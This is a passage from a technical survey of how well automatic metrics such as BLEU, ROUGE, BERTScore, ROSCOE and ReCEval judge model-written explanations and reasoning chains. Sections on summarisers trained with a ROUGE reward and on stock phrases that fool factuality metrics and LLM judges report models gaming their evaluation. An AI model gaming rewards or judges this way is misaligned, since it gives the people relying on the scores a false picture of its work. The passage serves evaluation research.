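| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues found agreement of 0.2 to 0.3 when people compared e-SNLI explanations. Agreement at that level would put BERTScore's true correlation at roughly 0.4 to 0.45, so noise in the ratings would explain part of the shortfall, but the metric would still be weak. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a similar case in which reliability was measured. Its predictions of how safe streets look correlated with human ratings at 0.262. The reliability of the ratings capped the possible correlation at 0.737, and correcting for this raised the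 correlation to only 0.355.

The metrics do better in the last column. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken-language tests, warns against treating the cap as the human standard. In that study, the cap on fluency scores was about 0.99, but a single trained rater correlated with the consensus at only 0.62. If one *e-ViL* rating has a reliability of 0.2, BERTScore agrees with the average about as well as another crowdworker would. This comparison makes BERTScore look too good in one respect, because much of a crowdworker's error is random and would average out with more crowdworkers, while BERTScore marks down the same valid alternative every time.

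Noise in the human ratings is also unlikely to explain the difference between datasets. For BERTScore to have the same true correlation on VCR as on VQA-X, the VCR ratings would need to be only about a tenth as reliable as the VQA-X ratings. Noise can't explain why BERTScore correlates better than BLEU-4 either, because both metrics are compared with the same ratings.

Rating only explanations of correct answers may also have lowered the correlations. The researchers thereby left out many of the worst explanations, and a narrower range of quality usually means a lower correlation. The models are also old. The best of them wrote its explanations with a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and crowdworkers marked between 7% and 14% of each model's explanations as nonsensical. Current models rarely write such nonsense, so a metric would have to detect subtler faults, which is probably harder.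 Newer correlations exist for medical rationales, but these are quite different from one-sentence explanations of a photograph.

### A more favourable result

The metrics did better when Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested them on explanations of Bayesian networks. These are diagrams whose arrows show which events influence which, for example that a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. People recruited online explained three such diagrams in their own words, and other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The resulting collection is called ExBAN. As references, the researchers used explanations with the maximum rating on both scales. The Spearman correlations over all three diagrams were:

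| Metric | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 |

On the third diagram alone, which shows how harvests and subsidies affect a price, BLEURT's correlation with human ratings reached 0.58 for informativeness and 0.53 for clarity, which is respectable for single texts. These results fit the view that text-similarity metrics do poorly when many different explanations are valid, because a diagram contains a fixed set of relationships and a good explanation has to mention most of them.

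Clinciu and colleagues made the task easier by removing explanations on which the raters were split. They counted ratings of 5 or more as good and lower ones as bad, and dropped any text for which the two counts differed by at most one. This left 142 texts, mostly ones that people clearly liked or clearly disliked. Even then, agreement between raters was only 0.377 for informativeness and 0.319 for clarity on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If alpha approximates the reliability of one rating and each text had three raters, the highest correlation a metric could reach with the informativeness ratings is about 0.80, and BLEURT's correlation, corrected for the raters' unreliability, is about 0.49.

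With so few texts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.39 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.52, so BLEURT's lead over ROUGE-L and the advantage over the *e-ViL* results may both be due to chance. METEOR, which was nearly the best metric for images, came last here on informativeness. People wrote all the explanations, so the study doesn't test how the metrics handle errors typical of models.

Individual scores could still be badly wrong. BERTScore gave the same score, 0.20, to an explanation with the top rating of 7 on both scales and to a garbled one rated 2 and 1.5, which ended "cost then buys??". BLEURT did separate the two, scoring them 0.51 and 0.30.

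### Grammar without sufficient reasons

Ratings of informativeness and clarity correlated at 0.82 in ExBAN, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a metric was measuring. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected more specific judgments in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*. Crowdworkers rated explanations of common-sense questions from ECQA on a scale from 1 to 3 for several properties, including grammar, sufficiency (whether the text says why this answer fits this question) and conciseness. BLEU and BERTScore both agreed strongly with the ratings on grammar but clearly disagreed with them on sufficiency and conciseness. Raters found a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores acceptable, and the same problem occurred to a lesser degree with BERTScore.

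Li and colleagues present this comparison as a chart without correlation coefficients, and the agreement on grammar may be less impressive than it sounds. Five of their six systems averaged between 2.88 and 2.97 out of 3 for grammar on ECQA, so a metric had few differences to detect. The average scores show the disagreement on the other two properties more clearly. When the researchers' method rewrote explanations from a large language model, the average rating rose from 1.73 to 2.59 for conciseness and from 2.02 to 2.17 for sufficiency. BLEU-4 fell from 3.15 to 2.78, and BERTScore rose only from 84.38 to 85.02.

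### Explanations that ignore the image

A fluent explanation can also describe things that are not in the picture. Ambsdorf's master's thesis, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2022), tested this with e-UG, the best of the four *e-ViL* models. One part of e-UG uses the image and the question to predict an answer, and another part writes the explanation. Ambsdorf trained a version in which the writing part received the question and the answer but no information from the image.

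| Version of e-UG | METEOR, e-SNLI-VE | BERTScore, e-SNLI-VE | METEOR, VQA-X | BERTScore, VQA-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image features | 19.24 | 81.56 | 20.56 | 86.37 |
| Without image features | 19.15 | 81.19 | 21.63 | 86.61 |

Removing the image features barely changed the scores on e-SNLI-VE and slightly raised them on VQA-X, but the explanations written without the image contained invented details. One example paired a photograph of someone riding a horse with the hypothesis that a person is ordering an omelette at a diner. The full model correctly explained that nobody does both at once, while the version without image features wrote that being at a diner rules out being at a restaurant.

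Ambsdorf judged the explanations by looking through examples himself, so the thesis does not establish how often such inventions occur. The metrics were also somewhat sensitive to what the writing part received. METEOR on e-SNLI-VE fell to 8.75 when it received only the answer.

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled test with human ratings. Models for VQA-X and CLEVR-X (questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects) received either a colour image or a greyscale copy. The human study used questions that the models answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. The explanations for greyscale images still mentioned colours. When asked about the season in a greyscale image, one model answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry.

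Participants, who always saw the colour image, mostly gave the models top marks in the colour condition and bottom marks in the greyscale condition. BERTScore fell by at most 0.02 between the two, and for one model on VQA-X it was 0.72 in both. The comparison puts BERTScore at a slight disadvantage, because participants also saw the wrong answers and rated the system's abilities, while BERTScore compared only the explanations with their references. Still, the results suggest that adding explanations of wrong answers to the *e-ViL* study might not have raised the correlations much.

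Checking an explanation against the image avoids the need for a reference. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) does this with a score for visual fidelity, meaning how true the explanation is to the image, and compares the score with two experts' judgments of 100 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68 between the two experts, and 0.51 and 0.49 between the score and each expert. The score's agreement with the experts was therefore moderate, the sample was small, and one of the experts was an author of the paper. An explanation can also be true to the image without justifying the answer. Failure to justify the answer was the most common fault that crowdworkers found in the *e-ViL* explanations.

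## Stock phrases that score well without explaining

The nonsensical explanation in *e-ViL*, "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time", follows a common pattern for explaining a contradiction, "somebody cannot do X and Y at the same time". Another model in that study wrote that people cannot be walking and flying kites at the same time. In the crowd study by Schuff and colleagues, four of the six systems' explanations for the accordion pair end in "at the same time", including "people can not be playing and angry at the same time". When the reference explanation also uses this pattern, such a sentence shares most of its words with the reference, whatever X and Y are.

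Suppose the reference were "People cannot be flying and walking at the same time". Both sentences have ten words, so the brevity penalty is 1. The second "flying" gets no credit because of clipping, and the mismatch also breaks two word pairs, three triples and four sequences of four words. The precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and their geometric mean is about 0.66. The table also includes a sentence that gets both activities wrong, and the good explanation that the best *e-ViL* model generated for the same picture.

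| Candidate | Explains the contradiction? | BLEU (unsmoothed) | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot be flying and flying at the same time | No, nonsense | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| People cannot be eating and sleeping at the same time | No, irrelevant | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street | Yes | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The pattern alone has a BLEU score of 0.39, almost twice that of the good explanation. But this reference is invented. The real one, about a construction site, doesn't use the pattern, and all three sentences have an unsmoothed BLEU score of zero against it. A stock phrase's effect on the score therefore depends on how often the references contain it.

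BERTScore may be even more lenient with the repeated word because it doesn't clip, so both occurrences of "flying" can match the single "flying" in the reference. Precision stays high, and only recall falls, since "walking" has no exact counterpart. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that would help. It sets each word's weight to the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. If a quarter of the references contain "same" and one in a thousand contains "walking", the weights are 1.4 and 6.9. In their translation tests, the weighting changed most system-level correlations by less than 0.01, but it would probably help more with templated explanations.

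### Templates in the e-SNLI data

Most explanations in e-SNLI-VE come from e-SNLI, whose creators had already tried to remove templates. According to the NeurIPS paper on the dataset, they graded 1,000 of the crowdworkers' explanations and counted an explanation as incorrect if it merely repeated the two sentences inside a stock phrase. Each label had its own patterns:

| Label | Typical template |
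|---|---|
| Entailment | [entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis] |
| Neutral | Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis] |
| Contradiction | It can either be [entire premise] or [entire hypothesis] |

Researchers compiled a list of stock-phrase templates and searched a whole dataset of explanations for any with an edit distance below 10 from a template. (Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.) The search flagged 11% of the explanations, and crowdworkers replaced them. The final error rate was 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment, partly because the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

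This filter caught templates that contained the whole premise or hypothesis, but not shorter ones built around a few key words. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) reports that e-SNLI explanations still "largely follow" templates specific to each label, such as "X implies Y" or "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". The crowdworkers weren't told to write this way, and the paper attributes the patterns to the task and the sentence pairs. Only 2.6% of a model's explanations for the test set contained neither a negation nor one of the paper's listed templates. The other 97.4% aren't necessarily empty, because the list includes forms as general as "X is Y", which fits a good explanation such as "A dog is an animal".

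An explanation that follows a template can still be correct. In one test pair, the premise describes a female doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis describes a man eating a sandwich. The dataset's creators gave full marks to "A man is not a woman" and none to "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously". Both explanations fit standard templates for contradiction, but the second is false because people can look at something while they eat.

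The wording also reveals the label, a form of label leakage. A network given only the explanation predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test set. A model that predicts the right label can therefore guess much of the phrasing without finding a reason for that label.

### Models that learned the pattern from people

The e-SNLI models learned by predicting the next word of human explanations, and the researchers chose among versions by label accuracy or by how well they predicted text. Neither training nor selection used BLEU. To compare the models with people, the researchers used BLEU to score the third human explanation of each sentence pair against the first two, then scored the models' explanations against the same two. They also graded explanations from each model by hand.

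| Source of explanations | BLEU | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.51 | about 90 |
| Model that predicts the label first | 22.40 | 34.68 |
| Model that explains first | 24.14 | 49.8 |
| Model that explains first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27 |

BLEU ranked the three models in the same order as the manual grades, which counts in its favour. But it scored people's explanations about the same as the worst model's and about five points below the best model's. The models probably matched or beat people on BLEU by using the most common phrasing. The 90% figure comes from a check of 1,000 examples across the dataset, so it is only a rough guide to the test explanations.

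The researchers also trained a model to generate explanations from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. Only 6.83 of its first 100 explanations were correct, counting partial credit, although a separate label predictor with the same restriction got 66 of the first 100 labels right. The paper does not report a BLEU score for the explanation model, which would have indicated how well typical phrasing scores when the premise is missing.

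Camburu and colleagues tested the model with the highest BLEU score for contradictions between its own explanations. For each explanation, they constructed conflicting statements by either deleting a "not" or moving its terms into a template for another label. For example, "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "not all dog are animal". A second network, trained to infer a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, then proposed a hypothesis that might lead the model to produce the conflicting statement. The attempt succeeded only if the model wrote that statement word for word.

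The method found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test pairs. In a manual check of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which implies about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. The model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" for the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, but "Snowboarding is not done outside" for the hypothesis that he is outside. Scoring either sentence against the other as the reference gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.89.

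These contradictions may be rare on ordinary inputs. Camburu and colleagues found none when they read samples of the model's test explanations, and the model handled pairs such as "swan" and "bird" correctly in both directions. However, the method missed any contradiction that was worded slightly differently. The study also doesn't establish whether the model explained its decision inaccurately or made a bad decision. It did not test similarity metrics, but it shows that a model can learn the usual forms of explanation without a consistent grasp of the facts in them.

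### Summarisers trained to raise ROUGE

Training that rewards a higher score can also teach a system to exploit the metric. Choosing a model's settings by similarity scores, as *e-ViL* did, creates a mild pressure to do this. Reinforcement learning makes the pressure much stronger, and early work on summarisation shows the result.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first trained a model to predict the next word of human summaries of news articles. They then trained it further with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model produced one summary by random sampling, yˢ, and another by always taking the most probable word, ŷ. With r for the ROUGE-L score, the training minimised

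$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\ldots,y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

where x is the article. If the sampled summary scores higher than the other, the bracket is negative, and minimising the loss makes the sampled words more probable. A third version combined this loss with ordinary next-word training. Five crowdworkers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

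| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. Its most common fault was short, truncated sentences near the end of a summary. Its summary of an article about a Formula One race ends "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also states that Jenson Button "has out-qualified", though in the article it was Hamilton who did. This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the summary by the model trained on next-word prediction. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward did not solve the problem, as summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

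Training on a mix of next-word loss and a ROUGE reward improved both ROUGE scores and human ratings over ordinary training, which is evidence in ROUGE's favour. The next-word loss apparently kept the text readable while the reward improved its content. A similarity score can therefore be a useful part of a training signal, and BLEU can serve as a reward in the same way. But high scores meant much less when the model trained on the similarity score alone.

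*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found a similar pattern with a different system. Training with ROUGE as the reward again produced higher ROUGE scores, but three people who compared summaries of 20 articles rated those from the version trained with a learned reward significantly higher. Six summaries contained redundant sentences when ROUGE-L was the reward, compared with two when the reward was learned. The sample is small, and both studies used models that are now very old and tested summaries rather than explanations.

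A system built to exploit BLEU on e-SNLI could predict the label, choose a matching template and copy a phrase from each sentence into the gaps. No study seems to have measured how well this would score on an explanation benchmark, and the closest tests used other kinds of text. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) tested the metrics' preference for frequent word sequences by submitting a single training sentence as the output for an entire test set. It also found that errors in very frequent sequences lower metric scores, but errors in rare words affect them little. In an explanation, the template supplies the frequent sequences, and the reason often depends on the rarer words.

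Stock phrases can also raise scores on metrics that compare a text with something other than a reference answer. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) examined metrics that check a summary against its source document. Submitting a fixed phrase with no factual content raised several of the scores by more than 0.2. Adding such phrases to the end of real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting factual errors did. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that LLM judges can also accept an opening phrase with no content in place of a solution.

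### A BERTScore of 0.74 for nonsense

Even nonsense can get a BERTScore that looks high. In *SciGen*, a 2021 study by Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues, models had to describe tables of results from scientific papers. Doing this well requires some arithmetic, such as finding the largest improvement. Without any training on the task, the models wrote nonsense that scored 0.74 to 0.76, which Moosavi and colleagues cited as evidence against the metric.

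Leiter and colleagues are right that BERTScore's narrow range makes 0.74 meaningless by itself. With a baseline b, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from a million pairs of random sentences, the rescaled version of a score S is

$$S' = \frac{S - b}{1 - b}$$

The baseline depends on the language and the embedding model. If it were 0.70, a raw score of 0.74 would become 0.13 and 0.84 would become 0.47, so the nonsense would no longer look good. ROUGE has a similar problem on longer or more varied texts. *RECOM* (2026) covers answers to questions from 11,528 Reddit posts. One model's highest ROUGE-1 score against the available responses averaged 0.23, while randomly paired texts averaged 0.16.

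Raw BERTScores therefore need to be compared with those of other systems or with a baseline. Moosavi and colleagues' results allow such comparisons because the researchers also split the descriptions of 58 tables into separate statements and checked how many were factually correct. The three training sets contained 200, about 13,600 and about 40,000 examples.

| Model | Training data | Raw BERTScore | Correct statements (%) |
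|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Small | 0.84 | 10 |
| BART | Medium | 0.84 | 39 |
| BART | Large | 0.84 | 22 |
| T5-large | Small | 0.81 | 8 |
| T5-large | Medium | 0.83 | 39 |
| T5-large | Large | 0.83 | 35 |

BERTScore separates the trained models from the untrained ones. Among the trained versions of BART, however, it is the same to two decimal places, even though the share of correct statements varies almost fourfold. When T5-large improves from the small to the medium training set, its BERTScore rises by only 0.02.

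Moosavi and colleagues also compare two descriptions of the same table. In the correct one, an added feature improves two systems, and in the incorrect one, it makes both significantly worse. BERTScore gives the correct description 0.86 and the incorrect one 0.87, and rescaling would not change that order. BLEU, MoverScore and BLEURT also score the incorrect description slightly higher, and only METEOR scores the correct one higher.

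## Scores built for reasoning chains: ROSCOE and ReCEval

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore give a whole text one score, so an error in one statement can have little effect on the result. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this while still using embeddings. They split a reasoning chain into steps, usually one sentence each, and compare the steps with the problem and with each other. Most of their 18 scores need no reference, which is useful because few problems come with a human-written solution.

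### How ROSCOE scores a chain

A language model turns each step hᵢ and each sentence sⱼ of the problem into a vector. The alignment of a step is its similarity to the closest sentence in the problem:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

The formula rescales the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1, so that a best match of 0.6 becomes 0.8. The average over all N steps gives one of the suite's scores, Faithfulness-Step:

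$$\text{Faithfulness-Step} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i$$

"Faithfulness" here means closeness to the problem, and a low average suggests that the chain has misread the problem or drifted away from it.

However, alignment can't show whether a step is valid. In the apple problem, "7 apples are left" and "8 apples are left" should align about equally well with a question that mentions only the 12 and the 5. Similarly, in a problem from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths questions, Rory orders two sandwiches, two bags of chips and two cookies, but the chain adds up the price of only one of each. A version of the score that also compares single words gave this chain 0.801, among the highest in the dataset.

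Other scores in the suite look for specific faults. Repetition-Token is low if any step closely resembles an earlier one, and Repetition-Step does the same with whole-sentence vectors. Info-Chain compares one vector for the entire chain with one for the entire problem. To find contradictions, ROSCOE uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts another:

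$$\text{Self-Consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\; p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

The formula takes the maximum because a single contradiction can ruin an argument. Source-Consistency compares the steps with the problem in the same way. It gave 0.976 to a chain that denied people in a queue for beer and curry were standing in line, on the grounds that they were "not just standing in line". The remaining scores measure grammar and how predictable the wording is to GPT-2.

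Golovneva and colleagues based the suite on a taxonomy of nine types of error, which they drew up after reading chains written by language models. The last column of the table shows how many of 200 GSM8K chains contained each type, according to expert annotators.

| Error | Meaning | GSM8K chains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Information needed for the answer is absent | 81 |
| Commonsense | General knowledge is wrong, such as the number of inches in a foot | 58 |
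| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or don't follow | 57 |
| Factuality | A detail conflicts with the problem | 56 |
| Redundancy | True information that the answer doesn't need | 13 |
| Hallucination | Irrelevant or wrong information that the problem doesn't contain | 8 |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | 7 |
| Grammar | The language is faulty | 4 |
| Repetition | A step restates an earlier one | 2 |

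### Two tests and a rank correlation

The first test used human-written solutions from six datasets. The researchers damaged half of them using 12 rules, such as repeating a step, deleting one, negating one or replacing a number. In the second test, five experts marked the errors in 965 chains that language models had written for five datasets, taking about two and a half minutes per chain. The researchers had found it hard to get accurate annotations from crowdworkers, even when they paid more than $30 an hour.

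Both tests ask whether a score separates chains with an error from chains without it, which Somers' D measures. It considers every pair made up of one sound chain and one flawed chain:

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs where the sound chain scores higher} - \text{pairs where the flawed chain scores higher}}{\text{all such pairs}}$$

Suppose two sound chains score 0.9 and 0.6, and two flawed ones score 0.7 and 0.4. The sound chain scores higher in three of the four pairs, so D is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. D is 1 if every sound chain scores higher than every flawed one, and about 0 if the scores are random. When chains are rated from 1 to 5 for overall quality, D compares pairs with different ratings.

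The table gives the main results for MATH (competition problems), GSM8K and CosmosQA (questions about everyday stories). Ranges cover three embedding models.

| Score | MATH, inserted errors | GSM8K, human judgments | CosmosQA, human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.156 | 0.252 | −0.441 |
| BERTScore | 0.124 | 0.235 | −0.420 |
| ROSCOE, alignment group | 0.936 to 0.939 | 0.392 to 0.500 | 0.555 to 0.638 |
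| ROSCOE, whole-text similarity group | 0.924 to 0.949 | 0.471 to 0.638 | 0.593 to 0.658 |
| ROSCOE, contradiction group | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.444 |

Excluding ties, ROUGE-L ranked a sound MATH solution above a damaged one 58% of the time, compared with 97% for ROSCOE's alignment group. ROSCOE's lead is much smaller on errors that models made themselves.

### Different errors behind the same table

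Each figure in that table is the highest significant result over all error types, and for ROSCOE also over all the scores in a group, so two figures in one column can refer to different error types. The 0.939 on MATH is Repetition-Token's result for detecting steps that the researchers had copied word for word. Repetition-Token does slightly worse than guessing at detecting a replaced number. The next table separates the error types and shows Info-Chain with and without the extra training that the researchers gave one of the embedding models.

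| Error inserted in MATH | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Repetition-Token | Info-Chain, before training | Info-Chain, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated step | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.939 | 0.028 | 0.679 |
| Replaced number | 0.018 | 0.029 | −0.058 | 0.078 | 0.698 |
| Replaced operation | 0.008 | 0.016 | −0.035 | 0.051 | 0.757 |
| Negated step | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.180 | 0.777 |
| Deleted step | 0.075 | 0.089 | −0.073 | 0.071 | 0.216 |

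The extra training explains the last column. Golovneva and colleagues trained the embedding model to place a problem close to its correct solution and far from a damaged copy of that solution, and Info-Chain measures this closeness. The test problems were new, but the same rules produced the damage in training and testing. After training, Info-Chain works more like a detector for those 12 kinds of damage than a general measure of similarity.

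The detector was not reliable on the errors that experts found in GSM8K. The trained Info-Chain scored 0.080 for factual, 0.059 for commonsense, 0.103 for logical and 0.121 for arithmetic errors, none significantly different from zero. Training also made some scores worse. Repetition-Step's correlation with overall quality fell from 0.322 to 0.199.

That 0.322 is also the best result for overall quality among the ROSCOE scores that use no reference, compared with 0.176 for ROUGE-L and 0.173 for BERTScore. This is a fairer comparison than the main table's 0.638 against 0.252, where ROSCOE's 0.638 is for redundancy and ROUGE-L's 0.252 is for missing steps. The experts found redundancy in only 13 of the 200 chains, and with so few, a score unrelated to the error would still fall outside ±0.33 about one time in twenty. The 0.500 is based on eight chains with hallucinations, for which the range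 is about ±0.41. ROSCOE's advantage on GSM8K therefore looks real but much smaller than it appears in the main table.

It is also odd that a measure of repetition is the best guide to quality. Chains by weaker models may have tended to repeat themselves, but correct arithmetic often contains similar sentences too. One correct chain about potted plants got a Repetition-Step score of 0.001, about as low as the two chains that did repeat themselves.

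ROUGE-L's −0.441 on CosmosQA needs similar care because it is the correlation for grammatical errors, which occurred in eight chains. Its correlation with overall quality was 0.011. ROUGE-L also had a correlation of −0.637 for redundancy, but the main table reports the higher of the two significant values. The negative correlation for redundancy makes sense, because a chain that copies large parts of the story shares many words with it. ROSCOE's alignment scores can also reward copying. One chain about a Russian siege, made up mostly of sentences copied from the passage, scored 0.966 on Info-Step, which averages the alignment in both directions.

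Missing steps were the most common error in all five human-judged datasets, but ROSCOE did not consistently detect them without a reference. A score that examines the steps in a chain has nothing to compare where a step is missing. On GSM8K, the score that did best on this error was again Repetition-Step, at 0.354.

A cut-off that separates good chains from bad ones in one dataset may not work in another. An Info-Chain threshold of about 0.95 works for detecting repeated steps in EntailmentBank, a collection of science questions with step-by-step proofs. In EQASC, a dataset of two-step explanations, the same threshold would reject almost every chain, including the undamaged ones. Golovneva and colleagues found this problem with the older metrics as well. Anyone filtering chains in a new subject would first need labelled examples from that subject.

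### The same metrics with a reference

In the main tables, ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare each chain with the problem, although both were designed to compare a text with a reference. This is a poor test of either metric because a solution has to include statements that aren't in the problem. The paper's appendix gives the results of comparing chains with references.

With inserted errors, ROUGE-L and BERTScore reached a perfect 1.000 on all six datasets. But this test is too easy, because the undamaged chains are the references themselves, so they get the maximum score and almost any change lowers it. ROUGE-L still failed completely when the operations in a calculation were replaced or shuffled. Its D was 0.000, meaning that the damage did not change its scores, probably because common ROUGE software discards symbols such as + and −. BERTScore detected nearly all of these changes.

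The human-judged chains are a more realistic test because models wrote them independently of the references. The table shows correlations with the experts' ratings of overall quality.

| Score | GSM8K, against the problem | GSM8K, against a reference | e-SNLI, against the problem | e-SNLI, against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.176 | 0.591 | 0.222 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore | 0.173 | 0.505 | 0.255 | 0.362 |
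| BLEURT | 0.160 | 0.487 | 0.154 | 0.221 |
| Best ROSCOE score | 0.322 | 0.806 | 0.295 | 0.428 |

On GSM8K, ROUGE-L with a reference agrees with the experts far better than any reference-free ROSCOE score. It also reaches 0.730 for missing steps and 0.715 for arithmetic errors, although the second figure is based on seven chains. This is one of the best results for word overlap on any kind of written reasoning, probably because most correct solutions to a simple maths problem contain the same few numbers and the model wrote its calculations in the same notation as the references. A chain that goes wrong early has different numbers from then on, so it overlaps less with the reference at every later step.

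ROUGE-L does barely better with e-SNLI's references than with the problem text. Its D for logical errors is −0.351, so chains with faulty logic tended to score higher than chains without it. Only 17 chains had such errors, but the result fits the earlier evidence that good explanations of a sentence pair vary widely and that bad ones can use familiar wording.

ROSCOE also improves with a reference. The 0.806 comes from a score that penalises a step only if it is far from both the problem and the reference, which allows for relevant facts that only one of them contains. That result used an embedding model without the extra training, and the same score reached only 0.466 with the specially trained model. Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026) object in *EvalQReason* that ROSCOE's reliance on references makes it less able to accommodate different lines of reasoning. Their objection applies to these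 reference-based scores but not to most of the suite.

### ReCEval: does the conclusion follow?

A year after ROSCOE, *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treated a reasoning chain as an informal proof. It replaced similarity with correctness, which is whether each step follows from its premises, and informativeness, which is whether each step brings the reader closer to the answer.

ReCEval first splits each step into units with one claim each, using a tool that finds subjects, verbs and objects. It labels one unit as the conclusion and any others as premises. In a model-written chain about what keeps the Moon in orbit around the Earth, the first step is that the Moon is a kind of moon and the Earth is a kind of planet, "so the moon and earth are planets". The last unit is the conclusion, and the premises don't support it. An alignment score might still be high because the step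 uses the same words as the problem.

A natural language inference model then estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A second check looks for contradictions between the conclusion and either the problem or earlier conclusions. The entailment check is stricter, because an invented claim often contradicts nothing. In tests on EntailmentBank, the entailment check scored 0.71 for invented statements, while the contradiction check alone scored only 0.14. Since people often leave out obvious premises, Prasad and colleagues also offer a looser version that measures how easily a language model can produce the conclusion from the premises.

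For informativeness, ReCEval measures how much a step sᵢ raises the probability p of the chain's final answer â, as estimated by fine-tuned language models:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log p(\hat{a} \mid s_1,\ldots,s_i) - \log p(\hat{a} \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

If a step raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. A step that repeats an earlier one should leave the probability at 0.8 and have a gain of zero. Because â is the answer the chain gives, a step towards a wrong answer can also have a high gain, and so can a step that only states the answer. Informativeness therefore has to be used together with the correctness check.

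On each measure, a chain gets the score of its worst step. Prasad and colleagues tested the scores on EntailmentBank with inserted errors, and changed the intermediate conclusions to make the errors harder to find. The table shows Somers' D, and for ROSCOE it gives the best result from any group.

| Inserted error | BERTScore | Best ROSCOE group | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
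| Negation | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Swapped steps | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Repeated step | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrased step | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

ReCEval's largest lead is on invented statements, where entailment matters most. EntailmentBank suits the method well because its proofs are written as explicit entailments. ReCEval's performance also depends on how it divides each step into premises and conclusions. When the researchers used the dataset's own divisions, the entailment check's score rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for invented statements and from 0.37 to 0.54 for swapped steps.

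The gains were smaller on the human-judged chains from the ROSCOE study. For overall quality on GSM8K, ReCEval scored 0.36 and the best ROSCOE group scored 0.28. But Prasad and colleagues compared ReCEval only with the version of ROSCOE that used specially trained embeddings. Golovneva and colleagues reported 0.322 for ROSCOE without that training, which halves ReCEval's lead. ReCEval also scored well below ROUGE-L, which reached 0.591 with a reference, and it is no better than ROSCOE at finding arithmetic errors, which Prasad and colleagues suggest leaving to a calculator. On DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, ReCEval scored 0.22 for overall quality and ROSCOE scored 0.20. Fewer than a fifth of the DROP chains had more than one step, so they hardly test a method for multi-step reasoning.

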